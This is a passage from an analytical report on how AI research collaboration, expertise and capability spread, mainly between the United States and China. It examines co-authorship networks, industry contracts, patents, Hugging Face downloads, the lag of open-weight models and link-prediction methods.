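Joint papers also have a home audience in both countries. Chinese researchers favour Chinese work, so they may notice an American-led paper more if it has a Chinese co-author. To test this, the researchers removed American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led ones, and the advantage again remained. But the test still counts Chinese citations to American-led joint papers, which a Chinese co-author would be most likely to attract. Counting only citations from third countries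 would be a stricter test.

This objection applies less to conference results. Joint papers were more likely to appear at five top AI conferences, where reviewers do not see the authors' names. This is good evidence that joint papers are better on average, but it does not show that collaboration improved them, because stronger teams could be more likely to collaborate.

Chinese-led papers gained more from partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than from American partners, so the advantage is not specific to collaboration between China and the United States. American-led papers gained most from Chinese partners, which leads AlShebli and colleagues to suggest that the United States may have more to lose from a separation. That conclusion requires the advantage to come from the collaboration itself. If joint papers do better because stronger researchers are more likely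 to write them, those researchers would go on producing good papers with other partners. The study shows that joint papers are among the better ones, but not how much either country would lose without them.

### Reading a lost link

Joint papers between two countries can become less common because governments discourage collaboration. The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage, and many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. ASPI attributes the fall in collaboration after 2019 partly to such policies. There is better evidence from the life sciences. Jia and colleagues, cited by AlShebli and colleagues, found that joint work fell markedly after the US investigated scientists with Chinese ties, and researchers said in interviews that the investigations had made them reluctant to collaborate.

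Timing alone doesn't show that the China Initiative reduced AI collaboration between the US and China. Wagner and Cai note that some collaborations form up to five years before their papers appear in a database. AI papers usually appear faster than that, but some of the papers missing in 2020 could reflect decisions made before the initiative. Collaboration also began to decline relative to expectation in the 2000s, when relations between the two countries were much better.

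A second possibility is that fewer students and researchers are moving. People who move keep writing with colleagues in the country they left, so a fall in migration could reduce joint papers for a decade or more. Among researchers who had moved from China to the United States, the share of papers with co-authors in China rose from 45% just after the move to 51% a decade later. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, though one professor's account is weak evidence of how far applications have fallen overall.

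The link can also weaken because China has more good partners at home. Suppose two countries each publish 10,000 papers, 1,000 of them joint. If one country's output grows to 40,000 and nothing else changes, joint papers fall from 10% to 2.5% of its output, even though nobody has stopped collaborating. ASPI's measure of intensity, which divides joint work by the geometric mean of the two outputs, would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Digital Science counted 156 Chinese institutions with more than 50 AI papers each in 2024, so researchers in China now have much less need to look abroad.

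Some links between the United States and China may disappear from publication records without any collaboration ending. A single author with posts in both countries can count as a link, and prosecutions over undisclosed ties gave such authors a reason to give up the second post or stop listing it. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced restrictions that appeared to exclude many Chinese companies, then reversed them four days later. According to The Wire China, China's main association of scientific societies still refuses to count papers at that year's conference as achievements. If Chinese researchers and their American co-authors publish elsewhere as a result, a study of NeurIPS papers alone will also show a drop in collaboration that a broader database does not.

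Comparing China's partners helps to separate these explanations. A stronger research base at home should weaken China's ties with every country, relative to its output. In ASPI's data, collaboration with the United States became less intense after 2019, but ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia grew much stronger over the two decades. The volume of joint American and Chinese work also fell, which growth at home would not cause by itself. Something specific to the relationship with the United States, either policy or reduced migration, must have contributed. Policy can itself reduce migration through visa restrictions and fear of investigation. These figures cover all 74 technologies, so the balance of causes could differ for AI.

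## Networks of universities, companies and labs

Each link between two countries is made up of links between particular universities, companies and laboratories. A network with these institutions as its nodes can show which companies draw on academic expertise and which laboratories work alone. But people use "partnership" for three different relationships between institutions, and publications show some of them better than others.

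| Relationship | Data that reveal it | What publications miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of two institutions write a paper together | Author lists and affiliations | Joint work that nobody published |
| One researcher holds posts at two institutions | Two affiliations beside one name; CVs and staff pages | Posts the author doesn't list, and advisory work |
| Two companies sign a contract for money, computing power or access to a model | Company announcements, stock market filings, regulators' investigations | Nearly everything |

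Joint papers are easy to confuse with dual affiliations. A professor who lists both a university and a company on a paper creates a link between them in the network, even if nobody else at the company worked on the paper.

### Papers by universities and companies

In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) studied 20,549 papers published from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large conferences that cover all of AI. Of these, 1,919 (9.3%) listed both a company and an academic institution. Their figures imply that companies wrote fewer than 300 papers on their own.

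The researchers took the affiliations from the PDFs because the usual databases, including Scopus and Web of Science, omitted papers from these conferences or recorded them inaccurately. The PDFs contained 25,581 different ways of writing an affiliation. Software matched 22,408 of these to a public register of research organisations, reducing them to 2,648 institutions. To sort the rest into companies and academic institutions, the researchers compared the results of a keyword rule, a web search and a trained classifier. Four people checked the disagreements by hand, which took about 35 hours.

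They classify every institution that isn't a company as academic, including hospitals, government laboratories and nonprofits. They also count affiliations rather than people, so a paper by one student who lists both a university and a company internship counts as a collaboration. The 9.3% therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which one person listed both affiliations.

The share of collaborative papers was flat until 2017, peaked around 2020 and then fell. Since 2012, about 80% of the first authors have been academics, and Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that academia leads these collaborations. But the first author is usually the person who wrote the paper, often a doctoral student, and may not have chosen the project or paid for the computing. The papers' topics don't show who leads either. The researchers trained a classifier to tell collaborative papers from academic ones by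 their abstracts, and it was right only 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would score about 50%.

Microsoft Research Asia, whose main laboratory is in Beijing, appeared on 612 of the collaborative papers, and the Chinese company Alibaba appeared on 544. Eight of the ten most frequent academic partners were Chinese, led by Zhejiang University with 321 papers. Google appeared on only 57 papers and is missing from the researchers' network diagram, which omits pairs of institutions with five or fewer joint papers. Such a diagram would also omit a company that wrote two papers with each of 28 universities.

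Google's low rank also reflects the choice of conferences. Li and colleagues, whose data cover 13 conferences, found that Google Research was the leading corporate collaborator in natural language processing and in web and search research. They suggest that companies such as Google do much of their machine-learning research internally because they have the computing power and data that universities lack.

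### How much collaboration to expect

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints posted on arXiv between 2021 and 2025. In most months, between 15% and 25% had authors from both academia and industry. To judge whether this was a lot, they compared it with a null model in which every paper draws its authors at random. If a share *p* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a paper with *k* authors will include both with probability

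1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Maganur and Kejriwal's published counts and average team sizes imply that *p* is about 0.72. A paper with five authors would then have an 80% chance of including both university and company researchers. They divided the actual share of mixed papers by the expected share and got between 0.23 and 0.37 in most months, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after correcting for papers with unknown affiliations. They conclude that the boom in generative AI may be strengthening the divide between universities and companies, and suggest that the cost of computing is a likely cause.

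The low ratio is weak evidence for this, because researchers in every sector mostly write with colleagues from their own institution. If the world's universities were split into two groups at random, the groups would probably also write fewer joint papers than random mixing predicts. The result also depends on the assumption that half of each mixed paper's authors work in industry. If only a fifth did, the expected share for a five-author paper would fall from 80% to 63%, and the ratio would rise by more than a quarter.

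After the correction, mixed papers made up 27% of papers in 2021 and 28% in 2025, so the boom has not visibly reduced collaboration between the two sectors. A small change could still have gone unnoticed, because about 37% of the 2025 papers had no known affiliation and the correction relies on 50 of them that the researchers checked by hand. That sample alone gives the 2025 figure a margin of error of about five percentage points.

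Universities have collaborated steadily on papers but have not kept a steady role in building models. In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wrote about industry's growing influence on AI research. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own and five with universities, while universities produced one alone. Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI lists for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation. Yet industry accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek, and at least three of Tsinghua's must have been joint work with partners outside academia.

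### What makes an institution central

*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the computer science coauthorship network* (2026) found that central researchers tend to work at prestigious institutions, based on 5,670 faculty members in American computer science departments that award doctorates. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) found that AI researchers with the most collaborators also had more publications and citations, worked in more varied areas and had more international ties.

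Neither pattern shows that a central position produces good research. Prestigious departments can hire people who are already well connected, and researchers who write more papers usually have more co-authors. To learn something from centrality that a paper count doesn't already show, analysts should compare institutions with similar output.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a post by a group of social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The leading AI companies produced a lot of the research but wrote few papers with outsiders, so universities held the most central positions in the network. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the network, and many of them had moved between academia and industry. These results are tentative because the sample is small and the students were still asking readers to check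 their data.

Like a link between countries, a link between two organizations can disappear if it depends on one person who holds posts at both and then leaves one. Rebuilding the network with one affiliation per author would show how much of it depends on such people.

### Contracts between labs, cloud providers and chip makers

The leading AI companies depend on each other in ways that produce no papers. The best official account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which ordered five companies to provide information about their agreements. It covers three partnerships, for which it gives these publicly reported amounts:

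| Partnership | Investment in the AI developer | Developer's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money invested returns to the investor as payment for computing power. Anthropic, for example, promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in it. If links are weighted by dollar amounts, adding investments and cloud spending together would therefore count some of the money twice.

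Companies also share knowledge through these contracts. At least one partnership lets engineers from one company work inside the other, and a company described these engineers as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. One contract term gave a cloud company the outputs of its partner's models, which the cloud company planned to use to train its own models. Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Amazon on the design of AI chips.

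Tacit knowledge spreads through this kind of close contact, which can happen without a joint paper. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained in 2023 why his company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." The FTC withheld company names in many passages of its report to protect trade secrets, so an analyst often can't tell which partnership includes which terms.

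Adding the companies that make the chips gives a network of seven companies. Nvidia supplies chips to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, which provide much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so it has links to Nvidia, Amazon and Google. The last column below shows how many companies rely on each one for chips or computing power, directly or through another company.

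| Company | Direct links | Betweenness | Companies relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| TSMC | 3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.0 | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the world's most capable models but are at the edge of this network. TSMC's betweenness is also close to zero, because the other companies have short paths to each other through Nvidia. Yet all six would lose most of their supply of new chips if TSMC stopped production. Betweenness is useful for tracing information, which can take another route when one is blocked, but for chips it matters more whether a customer could find another supplier.

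The central companies in a co-authorship network are different. None of Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most collaborative papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, where Amazon is tenth with 21. Microsoft is prominent in the co-authorship network because its researchers write many papers with Chinese universities, and in the other network because its cloud runs OpenAI's models. Nvidia or OpenAI might rank higher in data from other conferences, but no choice of conference would reveal TSMC's importance, which comes from its factories.

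A central position in the contract network is evidence that a company controls something others need, which matters for capability, but not that it has expertise in AI. TSMC, for example, can manufacture a chip without knowing how to train a model on it. The network also goes out of date quickly. It describes the position in January 2025, only two months after Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic, so a current assessment would need newer filings.

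### A US company's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, but much of its staff works in China. Yamauchi and Katsurai count it as Chinese, and this choice determines which country's companies come first. The table totals the papers of their ten leading companies with the lab counted as Chinese and then as American. A paper involving two of these companies counts twice.

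| Rule | Chinese companies | US companies | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location of the laboratory | 1,522 | 583 | 72% |
| By nationality of the owner | 910 | 1,195 | 43% |

For an analyst who wants to know where expertise sits and where it is likely to spread, location is the better guide. Researchers take their expertise with them when they change jobs, and one in Beijing can leave Microsoft for Alibaba or a Chinese university without moving. Tsinghua and Peking University are also among Microsoft's closest academic partners, so students there can learn from its staff.

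A laboratory's ownership is a better guide to its capability than its location, because the parent company decides what it works on, which computing power and unpublished code it can use, and whether it stays open. If Microsoft closed its laboratory in China, most of the researchers would probably stay in the country but lose access to Microsoft's resources. Microsoft would still have the code, but it would lose much of the researchers' skill.

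Britain has the same problem with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's models in Google's total of 12 notable models for 2025, but credits Britain with only one model in total that year. It credits a country with a model when at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A report signed only by "Google" doesn't show how much of the work took place in London.

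Claims about cities need the location too. Praas and colleagues describe Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of research at NeurIPS 2025, and foreign companies' laboratories help make a city a hub. If a dataset records each laboratory's location and owner, an analyst can calculate national totals by either one. If the ranking changes, as it does for these ten companies, the analyst should report both results.

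## Measuring how AI knowledge and capability spread

Networks show which people and institutions are connected, but not what passes between them. To measure diffusion, an analyst must first decide what is spreading. An idea has reached a group when its members cite or use it, and a capability has reached them when they can build or do the same thing themselves. A technology has spread through an economy when ordinary firms and public bodies use it in their work.

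| What spreads | Typical measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Time until the first citation, or until a country's first paper using the method | People cite ideas they can't apply, and use ideas they never cite |
| A capability | Time until a second group matches a model's test scores | Tests cover only some abilities |
| A technology | Adoption rate, such as the share of firms using it | Surveys differ in what they count as use |

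The time until a country publishes its first paper on a new method depends heavily on how many laboratories it has. Suppose every laboratory has a 1% chance each month of publishing its first paper on the method. The chance that at least one of *n* laboratories does so in a given month is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a country with ten laboratories and 95% for one with 300. The larger country will look faster even though its laboratories are no quicker. The time until a tenth of a country's laboratories have used the method is a fairer measure.

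### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, but did not fully explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its method, and let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days before R1 came out.

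The capability therefore reached a second company before the first had explained the idea in detail. Researchers who later used the method had DeepSeek's paper to cite, so counting citations would give China much of the credit for a kind of model that an American company released first.

R1, which matched o1-preview within about four months of its release, then spread widely. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, R1 had the most downloads, with 2.8% of the total. But a download doesn't show that a business uses the model. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost a sixth as much to deploy.

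### Influence, similarity and common causes

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's model soon after OpenAI released it, but this doesn't prove that DeepSeek learned from it. The release may have influenced DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked. The two companies may also have been similar enough to pursue the same approach independently, or both may have responded to a common cause, such as earlier published research. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's V3 model had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. DeepSeek was therefore already a strong developer before R1, which makes independent work more plausible but doesn't rule out influence.

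The same problem arises when a laboratory adopts a method after writing a paper with an earlier user. Suppose 100 laboratories work on language and 100 work on robotics. A new method is useful mainly for language, and the language laboratories are also more likely to have written a paper with one of its early users.

| | Linked to an early user | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Language laboratories adopting | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
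| Robotics laboratories adopting | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All laboratories adopting | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Linked laboratories adopt the method two and a half times as often, although the links have no effect at all.

Stanford HAI measures how similar two countries' AI patents are. For each technical category, it takes the smaller of the two countries' shares, then adds these up. If one country's patents are 50% vision, 30% language and 20% robotics, and another's are 30%, 50% and 20%, the overlap is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80%. India and Australia each overlap by nearly 80% with both the United States and China. Denmark overlaps by only 52% with the United States and 45% with China, because many of its AI patents concern wind power and other energy technology. Countries with a high overlap might adopt the same methods at the same time without any contact, so a high overlap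 doesn't show that one learned from the other.

Gallo and colleagues use the term "knowledge exchange" for citations between two countries. They found that between some pairs of countries, citations had risen relative to chance while joint papers had fallen, so a decline in collaboration doesn't necessarily mean that ideas have stopped spreading between them. But their null model doesn't control for how similar two countries' research is. They also add together the citations in both directions, so their results can't show which country learned from the other.

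Several research designs can help separate influence from the alternatives:

- Matching compares linked and unlinked laboratories with the same field, size and past record. This would remove the false effect in the table, but it can't correct for traits that nobody has measured.
- A timing check looks at laboratories that will form a link later. If they adopt the method as often as those that already have one, the link is probably not the cause.
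- A natural experiment uses an outside event that breaks some links, such as a new visa rule. Suppose adoption of new methods falls from 50% to 35% among laboratories that lose a partner, and from 50% to 45% among similar ones that don't. The lost link then accounts for ten points, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
- A randomised experiment creates links by lottery, for example by paying for half the applicants to visit another laboratory. This gives the strongest evidence but is rarely practical between rival companies or countries.
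- Tracing looks for details that could only have come from a particular source, such as copied code containing the same mistake. Collins did something similar when he asked each laser-builder where they had learned to make the device work.

### Patents and their citations

Patents also record how ideas spread, and they cover commercial work that may never appear in a paper. According to Stanford HAI, patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. A patent's forward citations are the references that later patents make to it.

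| | Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | Share of forward citations, 2010–24 | Patents still uncited after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 74.2% | 29.8% | 44% |
| United States | 12.1% | 51.9% | 19% |
| Europe | 3.0% | 4.2% | 35% |

Stanford HAI contrasts the large American share of citations with the small American share of patents, but the two figures cover different periods. The United States received 42.8% of grants in 2015, and those patents have had far longer to be cited than Chinese patents granted in 2024. As with papers, a fair comparison would use patents from the same year.

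The last column comes from a survival curve, which estimates the chance that a patent still has no citation a given time after publication. This method accounts for patents too new to have had a fair chance of being cited. Suppose 40 out of 100 patents receive a citation in their first year. Of the other 60, 20 are too new to have data for a second year, and ten of the remaining 40 receive their first citation in that year. The estimated share uncited after two years is 60/100 × 30/40 = 45%. Simply counting the uncited patents would give 50%. Only old patents have ten years of data, so China's 44% may not describe its recent patents.

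Citation rules also favour American patents. US law requires applicants to disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, which tends to produce long reference lists, and many of those references are to other American patents because applicants tend to cite patents from their own country. Stanford HAI warns that such differences may affect its results, and that researchers dispute how well forward citations measure technological impact.

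American patent filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in scientific papers, where Chinese researchers were much more inclined to cite American work than American researchers were to cite Chinese work. Differences in citation rules and in the number of patents available to cite probably explain much of the contrast, since it would be odd if Chinese scientists followed American research closely while Chinese inventors ignored American technology.

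Patents are also too slow for tracking the spread of frontier models. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, and most AI patents receive their first citation two to three years after publication. If OpenAI had filed an application on the day it released o1-preview, the application would normally have become public more than a year after DeepSeek matched the model.

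### Downloads from Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them more precise data than the public counts. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

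| Developer of the model | Whole period | Models created in the year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Britain | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |

Chinese developers overtook American ones in share of model downloads in the latest year, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounting for most of the Chinese share. But the lead is only 1.3 percentage points, and nearly 58% of downloads are of models from groups or individuals with no assigned country. Some of these groups only repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on cheaper computers, and one such group had 16.4% of recent downloads. Crediting these copies to the original developers could widen China's lead or reverse it.

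These percentages group downloads by the developer's country, so they show whose models people choose but not which countries are gaining access to them. The typical downloaded model is also far smaller than a frontier model. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters (weights), while the mean was about 20 billion because a few users downloaded very large ones.

### How released weights spread capability

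When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without any contact with its creators. Users don't need the tacit knowledge that went into training, because the model is already trained. A laboratory can gain a capability this way without a co-authored paper, a visit or a new employee, so a collaboration network would not show the transfer.

A company that downloads a model's weights can use and adapt the model but may still be unable to train its successor. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

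Adapted models can be unusually good evidence of influence. Longpre and colleagues collected records of which models derive from which others. If a model contains modified weights from an earlier one, the transfer certainly happened, so an analyst doesn't have to infer it from timing.

A developer can't undo a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can remove the model, which stops many casual users from finding it. But people who already have copies can keep sharing them, and the developer can't force them to install a fix.

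### How far open-weight models lag behind

The usual measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones is the time between the release of an open model's weights and the first release of a closed model that was at least as good. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

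Other estimates come from Epoch AI and from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software. Two government bodies also test models, Britain's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry, writing for Epoch AI, looks at hacking ability separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

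| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

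The choice of test explains some of these differences. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private software test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the earlier Opus 4.6.

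Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not the best of its time.

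Small errors in a score can also change the measured lag between open and closed models by months, because the closed frontier advances in jumps. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have equalled OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before it. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi extends 3.2 points below its score, so the data aren't precise enough to distinguish reliably between a five-month lag and an eight-month one.

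There is no clear trend in the lag. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Barry's later figure is at the top of that newer range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

All these figures compare public releases. A company may have had its model for months before releasing it, so the best laboratories' lead is probably longer. A particular user can also lag further behind than the best open model does, because the largest models need expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore separates the release lag from the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute, and from the use of a model for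 attack or defence.

### Adoption and the diffusion deficit

Even a country with excellent AI models gains little economically if few of its firms use them. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that most assessments of national power focus too much on who invents new technology and should give more weight to a country's ability to spread it through its economy. He says a country has a diffusion deficit if it invents a lot but adopts slowly, and a diffusion surplus if the reverse is true. He expects a country with a deficit to find its rise harder to sustain than its inventions suggest.

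Suppose an AI system raises output by 10% at every firm that uses it. A country's total output rises by 2% if the firms that adopt the system produce 20% of that output, and by 6% if they produce 60%. The gain does not depend on which country invented the system. Counts of papers, patents and leading models would show which country invented it, but not which country gained more.

Ding thinks China has a diffusion deficit, as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he points to Chinese businesses' slow adoption of digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues from this record and from regulatory obstacles that China will also struggle to put AI to use.

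This evidence mostly concerns older technologies, which may be a poor guide to AI. A firm has to buy and install robots or sensors, but it can use a language model through an ordinary internet connection. But firms that haven't digitised their records or machines have less for an AI system to work with. Surveying firms in both countries with the same questions about their use of AI would be a better test than measuring their adoption of older technology.

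Ding (2023) limited his own argument in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, accepting that measures of innovation may rightly come first for military power, control of supply chains and national prestige. A government might need only one laboratory with an advanced hacking model to gain a military advantage, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts AI. His argument therefore applies much more to long-term economic growth than to the spread of dangerous capabilities.

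Politics may also matter more than it does in Ding's theory. In the book roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner calls Ding's account of how technology changes the balance of power "apolitical". Governments can speed up adoption with subsidies or slow it down in rival countries by restricting exports, so a country's past rate of adoption need not continue.

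Another possible reply is that open-source AI is closing China's deficit, which the host asks Ding about in Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*. Free models make adoption cheaper for Chinese firms, but the Hugging Face data can't show whether those firms are using them. Firms in other countries can download the same Chinese models, so the largest economic gains could go to a country that had no part in developing them.

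## Predicting future collaborations and expertise

Co-authorship networks and diffusion records show which links have already formed, but an analyst worried about a dangerous technology would rather know which will form next. *Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research* (2025) defines link prediction as estimating how likely nodes are to connect in future, based on a network's existing connections and characteristics. Horawalavithana and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a system that applies link prediction to expertise in AI and nuclear technology.

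### Shared co-authors

The classic methods, which David Liben-Nowell and Jon Kleinberg tested on co-authorship networks in 2003, assume that two researchers are more likely to write a paper together if they have both worked with the same people. The simplest one counts their shared co-authors. The Adamic–Adar score gives more weight to a shared co-author who has worked with few others:

score = sum over shared co-authors of 1 / ln(that person's number of co-authors)

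A shared colleague with five co-authors adds 1/ln 5 = 0.62 to the score, while one with 200 adds only 0.19. The weights differ because someone who works with a few people is more likely to bring two of them together than the head of a huge project is.

*Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (Huang and Kim, 2026) tested these methods on communities within a network of nearly ten million AI researchers from OpenAlex. Adamic–Adar did best. Given one pair of researchers who later collaborated and one pair who did not, it scored the collaborating pair higher 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

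That test included only pairs who already shared a co-author. Between 79% and 83% of new collaborations were between people with no shared co-author, who all score zero. New collaborations were also rare among pairs with a shared co-author. Of 5,000 such pairs sampled in each of three periods, 47 later collaborated in the earliest period and seven in the latest.

Huang and Kim also used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from two authors' profiles whether they would collaborate. In the earliest period, it predicted collaboration for 43 of the 47 pairs who did collaborate, but also for somewhere between 60% and 90% of the pairs who did not. The profiles dated from 2024, so they could include topics that two authors took up only after they started working together.

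### How the PNNL system works

Horawalavithana and colleagues turn each paper into three types of dated links. A collaboration link joins two scientists, a partnership link joins a scientist to an institution, and an expertise link joins a scientist to a topic keyword.

Suppose Chen and Diaz, who work at different universities, publish a paper on machine translation in 2018. The paper adds several links to the data, all dated 2018: a collaboration link between them, a partnership link from each of them to a university, and an expertise link from each to "machine translation". The system must fill the gap in an entry such as (Chen, collaborates with, ?, 2020).

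The researchers built two versions. One divides history into snapshots, with a separate network for each period, such as a year for the machine-learning conferences or a month for Scopus. It works as follows:

1. Within each snapshot, a graph neural network describes every node by a list of numbers and updates each list using those of the node's neighbours. After two rounds of updates, Chen's list reflects Diaz's other co-authors as well as Diaz.
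2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, compares the lists from successive snapshots and learns how much weight to give each one. It also receives a summary of the whole network at each point.
3. The system estimates the probability of each possible link in the next snapshot.

The other version reads a continuous stream of links in date order. It keeps a memory for every node, again a list of numbers. When a new link arrives, the transformer updates both nodes' memories, based partly on the time since their previous links. To forecast a link, the system combines the two nodes' memories with those of their neighbours. This version can therefore use the order and spacing of links within a year, which a yearly snapshot loses.

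The researchers trained the networks to give higher probabilities to the links that formed next. They used a later year to choose settings, and tested the networks on the years after that.

| Dataset | Authors | Institutions | Links | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics (ACL) | 35,600 | 7,500 | 478,000 | 2010–18 | 2020–21 |
| Machine learning (ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS) | 48,500 | 1,800 | 210,000 | 2010–19 | 2021 |
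| Nuclear, Web of Science | 6,700 | 7,600 | 648,000 | 2015–18 | 2020–21 |
| Nuclear, Scopus | 3,300 | 7,200 | 431,000 | 2015–18 | 2020–21 |

The nuclear datasets are small because the researchers kept only prolific authors, with at least 20 papers in Web of Science or 15 in Scopus between 2015 and 2021. An earlier paper, *EXPERT* (Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues, 2022), introduced a public benchmark of seven such networks, with 3.5 million nodes and 34 million dated links. The benchmark's Web of Science network had 1.3 million scientists in the training years alone, compared with 6,700 in the later study.

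This selection makes the nuclear task easier in two ways. It removes most newcomers, who are the hardest people to forecast and perhaps the most interesting to someone watching for a new weapons programme. It also uses information from the test years. An author who stopped publishing in 2019 was less likely to reach 20 papers by 2021, so those selected are more likely than usual to have stayed active.

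### Ranking the true answer

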